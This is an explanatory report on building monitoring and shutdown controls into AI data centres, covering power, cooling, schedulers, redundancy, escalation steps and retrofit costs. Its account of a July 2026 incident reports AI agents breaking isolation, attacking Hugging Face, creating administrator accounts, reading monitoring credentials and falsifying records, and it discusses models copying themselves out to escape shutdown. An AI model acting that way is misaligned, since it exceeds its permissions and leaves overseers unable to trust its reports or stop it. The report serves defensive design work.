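# Designing monitoring and shutdown capability into AI data centres from the start

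## The parts of an AI data centre and where it can be watched or stopped

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses accelerators (chips built for AI computation, mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) and the machinery that powers, cools and connects them. Some sites train new models, some run finished models for users, and many do both. The 99 sites in a catalogue by Epoch AI, a research organisation, range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. On average they draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, because some machines are idle or under repair. Epoch AI identifies such sites in satellite images partly by their backup generators and the cooling equipment around them or on their roofs.

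Operators install generators because they design data centres to keep running through faults. Monitoring what the machines compute, or stopping them, works against that purpose, and a retrofit (adding a capability to a site already in service) has to fit around equipment that customers depend on.

Monitoring the inside of a data centre relies on telemetry and logs. Telemetry is the measurements that equipment reports continuously, such as power draw or temperature, and logs are stored records used to reconstruct events later. Shutdown means stopping computation, whereas throttling only slows it. A shutdown may apply to one workload (a job such as a training run, or a model answering users), one hall, or the whole site. Shutting down a whole site stops only the computation there, and a model stopped at one site may have a copy at another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis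 of catastrophic failures, distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of.

### An example site

A hypothetical site that draws 100 megawatts at full load and holds 50,000 accelerators uses 2 kilowatts per accelerator. That figure includes the chip, its share of the server and network, the cooling and the electrical losses.

A real campus in Abilene, Texas, has nearly the same proportions. According to insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025), the first phase has two buildings with a combined capacity of a little over 200 megawatts, each designed for up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators, so taken literally, this would give each accelerator about 28 watts, which is impossibly low. Epoch AI interprets the figure as 50,000 GB200 accelerators per building, which works out to about 2 kilowatts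 each.

The finished campus matches less well. Its eight buildings, with 50,000 accelerators each, share 1.2 gigawatts, or 3 kilowatts per accelerator, perhaps because the later buildings leave room for chips that use more power. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, provides a second check. It describes a site with about 400 racks that uses 55 megawatts in total, 50 of them for computing equipment. At 72 accelerators per rack, the total comes to 1.9 kilowatts per accelerator. The example therefore fits the GB200 generation, but its power per accelerator is probably low for later generations.

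Less than half of the 2 kilowatts reaches the chip. Epoch AI divides a site's peak power into nested shares (GPUs, servers, all computing equipment, whole facility). A December 2025 estimate in its *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share at about 40 per cent, which in the example is 0.8 kilowatts per accelerator, or 40 of the 100 megawatts. A meter at the gate is therefore a fairly imprecise measure of what the chips are doing.

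### From the grid to the chip

Power enters at high or medium voltage through a substation, where transformers step it down. ASHRAE's guidance gives 34.5 or 13.8 kilovolts for the incoming supply. A meter at the substation records the whole site's power draw. Opening the main breaker cuts off the grid supply, but computation continues on backup power. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 59 data centres, totalling about 90 gigawatts, plan to build their own generation. At a site with no grid connection, the generator breakers and fuel valves are used to cut the power instead of the utility's switch.

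Next, the switchgear, which consists of cabinets of breakers, divides the supply among the halls. Meters on each feeder show the load of one hall, and opening a hall's breakers cuts off its normal supply.

The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) sits between the switchgear and the computers, and its batteries carry the load for minutes until generators take over. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) recommends that the UPS absorb disturbances within milliseconds and then pass the sustained load to a central battery and on-site generation. UPS telemetry shows whether a hall is running on battery and how much charge remains. To stop the hall, an engineer has to disconnect the output side of the UPS, because disconnecting the input only switches the hall to battery power. Some sites run in an "eco mode", which *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI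 Workloads* (2026) includes in its site model. In that mode the computers bypass the UPS and draw power straight from the grid, so a meter on the UPS does not measure their load and switching off the UPS does not stop them.

Overhead conductors called busways then carry the current along the rows of racks. ASHRAE mentions ratings of 800 or 1,200 amperes and a supply at 415 volts. At that voltage, a 1,200-ampere busway can carry roughly 860 kilowatts, enough for six of the example site's racks at about 131 kilowatts each, or some 430 accelerators. The site has about 695 racks, so it needs more than a hundred busways, each with its own meter and breaker. A power distribution unit in each rack reports the rack's power draw and can switch the rack off.

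*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) maps the whole power chain and places battery units inside the rack as well as in the facility, so a battery may sit between the rack's incoming supply and its chips. After the rack batteries, converters on each server tray lower the voltage to about 1 volt at the chip.

The cooling system pumps liquid through cold plates on the accelerators. ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency* calls for sensors of temperature, pressure, flow and leaks. Together, their readings show where heat, and therefore computation, is concentrated. Shut-off valves can isolate a zone. Closing one slows the machines, because accelerators throttle to avoid damage when coolant gets too warm, but it is a crude way to stop them and puts the hardware at risk.

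### From the job scheduler to storage

To learn what a workload is for, one has to follow the job itself, because electrical measurements don't show its purpose. The job begins at the job scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to free machines. The scheduler's log records the account that submitted the job, the number of accelerators, and the start and end times. An administrator can also use the scheduler to cancel one workload without affecting the others. However, the log repeats what the user declared, so a job named "test" may be a large training run.

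The scheduler assigns the job to servers, each with ordinary processors, memory and several accelerators. Firmware, the low-level software stored in a device, starts and controls the hardware. Staff usually reach a server's controls over a management network, separate from the one that carries workloads. They can use it to read temperatures and power use, and to switch a server off even when its operating system has crashed. A server with suitable hardware can also supply remote attestation, a signed report of its hardware and the software it is running.

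Accelerators report their utilisation, memory use, power and temperature. An administrator can throttle an accelerator by lowering its power limit, or halt the program running on it. Researchers have also proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into AI hardware that enforce or prove compliance with a rule.

ASHRAE divides network traffic into east-west traffic, which passes between accelerators, and north-south traffic, which passes between users and servers. Switches count the data passing through every port. A network tap, which copies traffic from a cable without interrupting it, can supply the data itself, though encryption may make it unreadable. Disabling the ports that carry east-west traffic interrupts a training run by cutting the accelerators off from one another. Cutting only the link to the outside world stops the service to users but may leave a training run going.

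Storage holds the training data, the finished models and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a training run used to resume it. Access logs record who read or wrote these files. Revoking access stops a run from loading data or saving progress, though not necessarily at once. Data already on the disks survives a power cut.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, combines on-site inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements taken outside the chips, mechanisms on the chips, and reruns of declared workloads. It treats this combination as technically sufficient, with complete shutdown as the fallback, but leaves open whether outside measurements can cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

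### Training a model and serving it

A training cluster is a set of accelerators joined by a network fast enough for them to train one model together. In each step, the accelerators process different pieces of data, calculate how the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) should change, and exchange the results before any starts the next step. Song and colleagues describe thousands of GPUs operating in lockstep. If part of the cluster drops out, the run stalls until software removes or replaces the missing machines.

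Serving a model, also called inference, computes answers without changing the model's parameters. A common rule of thumb is that training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens (fragments of words) takes 6*ND* arithmetic operations, and serving it takes 2*N* operations per token.

Training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each accelerator sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, the example site would finish in about 28 days, while eight accelerators would take about 475 years. But eight are enough to run the model once it is trained. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on five accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each. The other three leave room for conversations in progress. Generating each token takes about two thousandths of a second of one accelerator's computing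 time.

That is the hardware for one copy. A popular service needs many copies and may fill the whole site, which has room for 6,250. Breaking the network in the right place halts a training run, but a service's copies do not depend on one another, so stopping the service means reaching every copy, including any at other sites.

Distinct power signatures would help tell training from serving, but the evidence for them is mixed. *Integrated Design Principles* associates training with power spikes and serving with a steadier load, but Song and colleagues cite measurements in which serving's power draw is also highly volatile. A flat power curve is therefore only a hint that a hall is not training.

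Training is commercially easier to interrupt than a service, because it can resume from a checkpoint, while contracts often require a service to maintain a given level of performance. Song and colleagues report that, per unit of electricity, interruptible work such as training is worth less than a tenth as much as on-demand work under such contracts.

### Operator, developer and tenant

The operator runs the site, the developer makes the model, and the tenant rents the computing capacity. One firm may fill all three roles, but several share them at Abilene. Crusoe designs, builds and operates the site and owns it through a joint venture, as AIM Research reports. Oracle supplies the racks, according to Converge Digest, and rents out their capacity. OpenAI is both tenant and developer. The philosopher Wesley Holliday says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI's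 GPT-6 Astra was trained there. The operator's job is therefore split between Crusoe, which is in charge of the building, and Oracle, which is in charge of the machines.

The firm that runs the building can monitor and cut off the power and coolant to every hall, but it may not know which workload it would be stopping. The firm that runs the machines has the scheduler's records and the network counters, but it may not know what a tenant's encrypted job contains. A developer can tell a training run from a routine test and can end it cleanly, but it cannot operate the breakers or see what neighbouring tenants are doing. A tenant that rents capacity only to run another firm's model may know little about how that model was developed. So an order to stop a particular model has to pass between firms before anyone can carry it out, unless they have agreed beforehand on who may use which controls.

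### Redundancy

Some people who discuss AI "kill switches" regard shutting down a single building as the easy case. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that it "could be trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug or blocking internet access. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise hold that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to scale, since AI systems run across many data centres around the world and there is no single plug to pull. It also mentions the sites' robust backup systems, which matter even when only one building has to stop.

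Shutting off one component may not stop a data centre, because designers of reliable facilities remove single points whose failure could take down the site. They install one more unit than the load needs (N+1) or a complete second set (2N). *Energy and Thermal Efficiency* recommends one or the other for the pumps and heat exchangers of an AI data centre, and power systems commonly follow the same principle. A training run that loses a server can also restart from its last checkpoint on a spare one. During commissioning, the staged testing before a new facility enters service, engineers deliberately cut supplies to confirm that the computers keep running.

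The central difficulty in shutting down a data centre is that the redundancy that keeps it running through faults will also keep it running through a poorly planned shutdown attempt. A transfer switch responds to a loss of voltage in the same way whether a storm or a safety officer caused it. Redundancy does help with monitoring, because a second telemetry path keeps delivering measurements after the first fails. A single point of shutdown can exist only if someone designs it. The most plausible design is one command that opens many breakers downstream of every battery, since no single switch at the example site is downstream of all the batteries.

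| Layer | What instruments or records show | Stopping action | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection, substation | Draw of the whole site | Open the main breaker | Everything on backup power |
| Switchgear | Draw of each hall | Open the hall's feeders | The hall, on batteries or a second feed |
| UPS and generators | Battery charge, source of supply | Disconnect the output side | Loads that bypass the UPS or have another supply |
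| Busway and rack | Draw of each row and rack | Open the busway breaker or switch off the rack | Racks with their own batteries or a second busway |
| Cooling | Temperature, flow, pressure, leaks | Close a zone's valves | Accelerators, throttled, until they overheat |
| Job scheduler | Account, size and times of each job | Cancel one workload | Jobs started outside the scheduler |
| Servers | Temperature, power, firmware version | Switch off over the management network | The same job, restarted on spare servers |
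| Accelerators | Utilisation, memory use, power | Throttle the chip or halt its program | Other accelerators |
| Network | Volume and direction of traffic | Disable ports or outside links | Work that needs no connection across the cut |
| Storage | Reads and writes of data and checkpoints | Revoke access | Work already loaded into memory |

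## Deciding what must be detected, what must stop and how fast

Designers must decide what the site has to stop, and how quickly, before they can choose among stopping points. A usable requirement specifies an event, the smallest unit that has to stop, a time limit, the evidence to keep, and who might try to prevent the stop. An example is "If a workload contacts an address outside its approved list, the operator can stop that workload within 30 minutes, without the tenant's help, and still has its network records afterwards." An engineer can test this requirement and a supplier can price it, provided the designers write it before they freeze the design and order equipment. "The operator can shut down a dangerous workload" is too vague to build from because it doesn't specify which signs of danger count, whether the rest of the hall may go down too, or whether an hour is soon enough.

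Comer and Young (2026) use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, to derive such requirements for an AI data centre facing a nation-state attacker. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each command could lead to a loss. A shutdown command could do so in four ways: nobody gives it, someone gives it by mistake and takes down a hospital's service, it arrives after the damage, or someone lifts it before fixing the cause. Comer and Young caution that refining the requirements accurately takes subject-matter experts, so a designer can't just copy another site's list.

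### The escalation ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system as a ladder of six steps.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm deploying the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
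| 2. Voluntary network disconnection, withdrawal of credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
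| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms have to act, one missed path is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Cutting the grid supply comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. Colgan and colleagues expect it to matter when the developer refuses or is unable to act, when its monitoring and credentials have been turned against it, or when it cannot get agreement in time that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving the people in charge.

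In one example, a fairly ordinary mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, where several firms rent space. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while giving the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version or the hardware.

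Most steps on the ladder depend on people outside the building, and US authorities currently have no quick legal way to order a power cut. But the designer can address several of the failures, for instance by placing breakers downstream of the backup batteries. The designer can also prepare several steps in advance, so that responders don't have to wait for one to fail before starting the next.

RAND's earlier report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), covers similar ground more generally. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues adopt that definition. The RAND report divides the work into detection, escalation and containment, and advises governments and developers. It finds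 no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Its recommendations include regular exercises and containment measures that are "rapid and flexible".

The Brown paper is more useful for designing a building because it assigns each action to someone and gives a reason it might fail. RAND's report is stronger on preparation, especially the need to agree on thresholds and rehearse. But "rapid" has to be defined in minutes before anyone can buy equipment to meet it.

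Designers also have to decide how much of the response to automate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control and deliberate, authorised escalation against a system that is actively resisting. But responders may not know which kind of incident they are facing. A reasonable compromise is to automate a small, reversible action, such as cutting one workload's outside connections, and leave larger shutdowns to people.

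### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long sequences of actions) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI, which had been testing the agents' hacking ability, published a technical report in August. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own account on 26 August.

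*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and the data they had lacked a small fraction of the activity. They did not verify OpenAI's report, the source for the discovery and containment dates.

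According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 on 11 July, and the attack continued until 13 July. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI intervened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and said so on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

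OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, more than eight days after the first breach. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, and the next day they found evidence connecting the runs to Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that all workloads using the main model's family had stopped by 23 July. It halted all training and inference related to that model on 25 July and shut down one further checkpoint on 29 July.

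Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June an alert led responders to the same kind of evaluation and to an earlier message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline and applied fixes, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had alerts on both occasions but no rule requiring a stop when an alert was unexplained, so better sensors alone would not have helped.

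Such a rule should depend on what a workload does, since intent is hard to establish. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's postmortem, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). It was working on its assigned test, so a responder looking for malice might have let it continue.

### What to detect and what to stop

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists indicators such as a model concealing its reasoning or circumventing a shutdown to finish a task. A developer may be able to detect these, but an operator who cannot read a tenant's data probably can't. The operator needs events that are visible from outside the workload:

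- a connection to an address that nobody approved;
- traffic between workloads that should be isolated;
- an administrator account that no employee created;
- accelerators running at high load with no matching entry in the job scheduler;
- telemetry that stops, or disagrees with an independent meter.

Several of these occurred at OpenAI, whose responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

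The Institute also grades warnings by level, placing signs seen only in research or controlled evaluations at level 1, below isolated incidents in production. That order makes sense for judging how far a problem has spread, but it would be a bad guide to where to put monitors, because the Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused more on internal coding than on research workloads. Test workloads at the example site therefore need at least as much monitoring as customer services.

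The smallest unit that operators must be able to stop separately depends on what else would stop with it. A copy of the trillion-parameter model occupies eight accelerators and accounts for 16 kilowatts. A 72-accelerator rack can hold nine such copies, which may belong to different tenants. Switching off the rack would stop all of them, so stopping only one requires a control at the server or in software.

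Shutdown controls also need to cover larger units. OpenAI is building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. The checkpoint it found on 29 July illustrates why the example site also needs to be able to stop every workload that uses a particular model or a version derived from it. To do that, the site needs an up-to-date inventory of which model is running where.

### Who may resist, and what evidence to keep

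Designers should set the requirements on the assumption that at least one party will not cooperate. The AI system may falsify records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Therefore, neither the evidence nor the shutdown command should depend on a password or key stored where a workload might reach it.

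A tenant may refuse to stop a profitable service, or may believe false logs and see no reason to stop. The operator's controls therefore have to work without the tenant's consent or software. An outsider may steal an administrator's credentials and either block a shutdown or trigger one as sabotage, so no single account should be able to do either.

An uncooperative operator is harder to deal with because it controls the building. The design can give an outside party independent measurements so that it can at least detect a refusal, but forcing the operator to comply takes legal authority.

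Responders need evidence to find out what else a system has touched. OpenAI connected its own incident to Hugging Face's partly through credentials in files it had preserved from an outside storage account. The earliest unauthorised file in its timeline dates from 20 April, 90 days before the July alert, so a site that deleted its logs after two months would have lost the earliest records before the alert. The example site keeps its logs for 180 days.

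Saving the contents of memory before a shutdown is feasible only for small units. The eight accelerators that run one copy of a model hold 1.6 terabytes, which takes under three minutes to save at 10 gigabytes a second. The whole site's accelerators hold 10,000 terabytes, so after a site shutdown investigators will have to rely on logs that equipment has already sent elsewhere.

### Deriving a time limit

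The time limit runs from the event to the end of the computation, so it must include the time for the monitor to detect the event, for someone to decide, and for the stop to take effect. OpenAI's timeline gives several estimates of how long that can take, depending on which sign the monitor detects.

The agents had access to the public internet for about 76 hours before the first breach of Hugging Face. They shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials about 19 hours before it. At 03:12 on 11 July, 86 minutes before the breach, they finished preparing the file they used in it. A site that needs a day to respond would have had to catch the first of these signs. To stop the breach even after missing the first two, a site would have to respond within 86 minutes.

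OpenAI's new goals take up most of that time. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitor flags concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That leaves 26 minutes for the monitor to flag the activity and for the pause to take effect. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible given how many signs there were, but the claim was made in hindsight about a known attack.

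The events of 19 July suggest a similar limit. Agents read the 956 secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, while OpenAI's responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs.

It isn't possible to tell from one incident how fast the next will be, and a more capable model may need less time. For the example site, 30 minutes is a reasonable limit, about a third of the shortest interval. That allows 10 minutes to detect the event and alert staff, 15 to decide and 5 to stop the workload. If nobody decides in time, the workload stops by default. OpenAI is working on a similar mechanism for evaluations when staff don't respond to an alert.

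False alarms are the main drawback of automatic stops. If a false alarm halts the 28-day training run described earlier for an hour once a week, the run loses 4 of its 672 hours, or 0.6 per cent, plus any work since the last checkpoint. A developer can probably tolerate that. A customer-facing service can't be interrupted so readily, so it needs either stronger evidence before an automatic stop or a person on duty who can decide within minutes.

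### If the model can copy itself

A common objection is that shutting down a site achieves nothing if the model can copy itself elsewhere first. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work on a system that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) notes that a slow legal process makes such a failure more likely. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system might leave dormant copies on other devices and return when the restrictions end.

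Whether the objection holds depends partly on bandwidth. The example model is 1,000 gigabytes, so it could be copied out over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds, long before anyone could respond. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would take about 2.2 hours, and less than a quarter of the model could get out in the 30 minutes allowed for a stop. Compressing the model to half its size would cut the full transfer to 67 minutes, still more than twice the limit.

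The cap has to apply to all workloads together. If 1,200 cooperating agents each sent 1 megabit per second, their combined traffic would exceed a gigabit per second. A cap also does little against a slow leak that nobody notices. At a steady 11 megabits per second, the whole example model could have been moved in the eight days between the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's alert.

An agent is easier to copy than the model it runs on. Its instructions and notes may fit in a small file that can be moved almost anywhere, but it still needs a model to run. The agents in the July incident ran code on several companies' machines while the models directing them remained in OpenAI's evaluation environment. Stopping the evaluation would have halted those agents everywhere, but it would not have removed the credentials and files they left behind. On 19 July, agents using a different model found some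 of that material and regained administrator access.

Stopping one site is worthwhile if the model's weights (its stored parameters) have not left that site, or if the copies elsewhere lack suitable hardware. It also helps when the site runs the model that directs agents on other machines, or holds enough of a training cluster that the run can't continue without it. If other copies exist at known sites, the shutdown can be part of a coordinated response. Stopping one site does little to contain a model whose weights are already public or whose copies are running at unidentified sites. In every case, responders have to revoke credentials and remove what the system left behind before restarting.

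### Requirements for the example site

In the table, "sourced" marks a number taken from a named document, "calculated" marks a number worked out from sourced numbers or the example site's assumptions, and "choice" marks a decision that another designer could reasonably make differently.

| Requirement | Value for the example site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Events that raise an alert | Unapproved connection, traffic between isolated workloads, unknown administrator account, undeclared accelerator use, missing or conflicting telemetry | Choice, informed by OpenAI's report |
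| Smallest unit to stop | One copy of the model: 8 accelerators, 16 kilowatts | Calculated |
| Larger units to stop | Every workload using one model or its derivatives, one tenant, one hall, the whole site | Choice |
| Event to alert | 10 minutes | Choice; OpenAI's goal is notification within 30 minutes after activity surfaces (sourced) |
| Automatic cut of a test or training workload's outside connections | 1 minute after the alert | Choice |
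| Time to decide | 15 minutes, then the workload stops by default; a customer service needs a person on duty or stronger evidence | Choice; OpenAI allows 30 minutes (sourced) |
| Time to stop one workload | 5 minutes after the decision | Choice |
| Total, event to stopped workload | 30 minutes | Choice; the shortest interval in the July incident was 86 minutes (calculated) |
| Time to stop the whole site | 30 minutes after the decision, with outside connections cut first | Choice, subject to safe limits for power and cooling |
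| Outbound data, all workloads together | 1 gigabit per second | Choice; a full copy of the model takes 2.2 hours (calculated) |
| Log retention | 180 days | Choice; the July investigation reached back 90 days before the alert (calculated) |
| Protection of evidence | Copies stored where no workload or tenant can alter them | Choice; about 7 per cent of evaluated transcripts contained falsified parts (sourced) |
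| Resistance to withstand | A hostile AI system, an unwilling tenant, or one stolen administrator account | Choice |
| Uncooperative operator | Independent measurements reach an outside party; compulsion needs legal authority | Choice |

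## Separating what must be built in from what can be added later

Some of the example site's requirements depend on decisions that are hard to reverse. An engineer can rewrite an alert rule in an afternoon, but a misplaced breaker may stay where it is for decades. Designers who identify early which mechanisms must be built in can spend their time on those.

### The sorting method

For each mechanism, the designer asks when the decision becomes fixed, how long the part lasts, and whether adding it later needs an outage.

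Decisions become fixed in a rough order, usually starting with the grid agreement. This sets the size of the connection and may limit how suddenly the site can drop its load, which matters for any plan to shut down 100 megawatts quickly. The electrical design determines where the breakers and batteries go, and it is hard to change once a manufacturer has started building the switchgear. Cabling becomes fixed when contractors fill the routes between racks. The chip order determines what can be verified about the accelerators using their built-in features. Firmware can change after delivery, though normally only the manufacturer can sign a new version. The operator can change its own software at any time.

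A design mistake lasts until the part is replaced. Switchgear and pipes commonly last for decades, but accelerators become outdated much sooner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If the first chips lack a feature, the operator has another chance to add it when it replaces them, but a badly placed breaker will outlast several generations of chips.

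Whether an addition needs an outage depends on the site's redundancy. If each hall has two complete power feeds, electricians can work on one while the other carries the load, although the hall has no backup in the meantime. If a hall has only one feed, its machines have to stop during the work.

A mechanism should be built in if adding it later would mean a long outage or scrapping equipment with years of life left. It belongs in the "prepared for" class if the device can be installed later but its space, connection or cable route must be there from the start. Anything that staff can add to a running site can come later.

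| Mechanism | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated breakers downstream of the batteries | Built in | Fitting them later cuts power to the racks they feed |
| Separate electrical supply for each hall | Built in | Halls that share a panel can't stop separately without rewiring |
| Shut-off valves for each cooling zone | Built in | Adding one usually means draining part of a filled loop |
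| Management network with its own cables | Built in | It has to reach all 695 or so racks |
| A small number of links to the outside | Built in | Merging scattered links later means recabling the edge of the network |
| Chips and servers that support remote attestation | Built in | The signing key needs protection in the hardware |
| Independent power meters | Prepared for | The sensors can wait, but they need room around the conductors and a cable route |
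| Network taps and traffic-recording devices | Prepared for | Designs are unsettled, but any of them will need ports and rack space |
| Secure processors beside the accelerators | Prepared for | The devices are still in development, but a free slot in each server would help |
| Extra log storage | Prepared for | Disks are easy to add where there is space and network capacity |
| Cap on outbound data | Added later | It is a setting on the boundary switches, if all outside links pass through them |
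| Alert rules and the default stop | Added later | They are software, and staff will revise them after false alarms anyway |
| Inventory of running models | Added later | It is record-keeping software |

"Added later" means that the operator can postpone the decision. The example site still needs its alert rules and outbound cap on the day it opens, because the requirements apply from then on.

### Preparing without installing

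Preparing for a mechanism means paying for the parts of it that would be disruptive to add, and leaving out the rest. In practice the builder installs four things empty:

- spare conduit, which is pipe for future cables, with a cord inside for pulling them through;
- unused ports on the switches where a tap or recording device would connect;
- rack space near the network boundary and the electrical rooms;
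- spare breaker positions, which are compartments in the switchgear with the connections in place but no breaker.

Even with these in place, installation may require an outage. An electrician may have to switch off one section of the switchgear to fit a breaker safely, but the work takes hours and the rest of the hall keeps running. Without the empty position, contractors might have to extend or replace the whole assembly.

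Reserving power is more expensive than reserving space. If the example site sets aside 100 kilowatts for future monitoring equipment, it can run 50 fewer accelerators. At an assumed rental price of 3 dollars per accelerator-hour, that costs about 1.3 million dollars a year, and the equipment may never be installed. It makes more sense to reserve the breaker position and let the accelerators use the power until the monitoring equipment needs it. The operator can then switch off a few machines to free the power.

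### What a retrofit costs

The cost of a retrofit has three parts:

*retrofit cost = equipment + labour + (idle accelerators × hours idle × price per accelerator-hour)*

Suppose the example site opened without breakers downstream of its batteries and has to close for 72 hours to add them. All 50,000 accelerators stand idle, so the site loses 3.6 million accelerator-hours, worth 10.8 million dollars at 3 dollars each. If the equipment costs 2 million dollars and the labour 1 million, both assumed for illustration, the total is 13.8 million dollars, of which 78 per cent is lost computing.

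The result depends heavily on the rental price, which varies with the type of chip and the length of the contract. Each one-dollar change in that price changes the total by 3.6 million dollars. The calculation also assumes that customers would have used every machine. If a fifth would have been idle anyway, the value of the lost time falls to about 8.6 million dollars. The 7,200 megawatt-hours of electricity saved would offset only about half a million dollars, at an assumed price of 70 dollars per megawatt-hour.

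Splitting the work into phases saves money only if it uses time when the machines would have been off anyway. If the site has ten halls of 5,000 accelerators and closes each in turn for 72 hours, it still loses 3.6 million accelerator-hours. But if each hall is already due for 48 hours of maintenance, the retrofit adds only 24 hours per hall, and the cost of lost time falls to $3.6 million. Labour might rise to $1.5 million because the crew has to return ten times, which would bring the total to $7.1 million, about half the cost of the single outage.

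That saving disappears if one training run occupies the whole site and can't continue on nine halls. The run would stop every time a hall closed, and the additional 240 hours of downtime would cost $36 million, more than three times the cost of the time lost in a single outage. The operator needs software that lets a run continue on fewer machines, or it has to schedule the work between runs.

Retrofits can also overrun. ASHRAE's *Retrofit & Modernization Strategies*, which is mainly about preparing older buildings for AI equipment, warns that the work must be done in live facilities and that drawings of the existing wiring are often out of date. It advises engineers to physically trace every breaker connection and pipe before designing anything. It also notes that even when the engineering is sound, AI retrofits often fail because staff are unused to the new procedures and faults. ASHRAE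 gives no figures for these problems, but at the example site each additional day of full outage would cost 3.6 million dollars.

Another reason to start measurement early is that it gives operators a baseline for later readings. ASHRAE's *Commissioning & Performance Validation* says that measurement and verification plans are often "almost an afterthought" and should begin at the start of design. Sensors that work during commissioning record how the equipment behaves when it is known to be healthy and under a known load. A meter fitted three years later may be just as accurate, but it cannot recover those early readings. ASHRAE is concerned with energy and reliability, but the same data would help an investigator who suspects an undeclared workload.

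### What verification researchers estimate

Most published work on retrofitting AI sites with monitoring equipment comes from researchers who study how countries could verify an AI treaty. They usually assume that a government is trying to cheat, which is harder to guard against than an uncooperative tenant. Their designs may therefore be more elaborate and have longer lead times than the example site needs.

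Researchers broadly agree that equipment outside the chip is easier to retrofit than functions inside it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that developers might design, build and deploy off-chip mechanisms in as little as several months of focused work. They expect new on-chip mechanisms to take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. But they say the difficulty, cost and time of deploying their network-based scheme at scale remain open questions, so "several months" is better treated as an optimistic minimum than as an estimate for a construction schedule.

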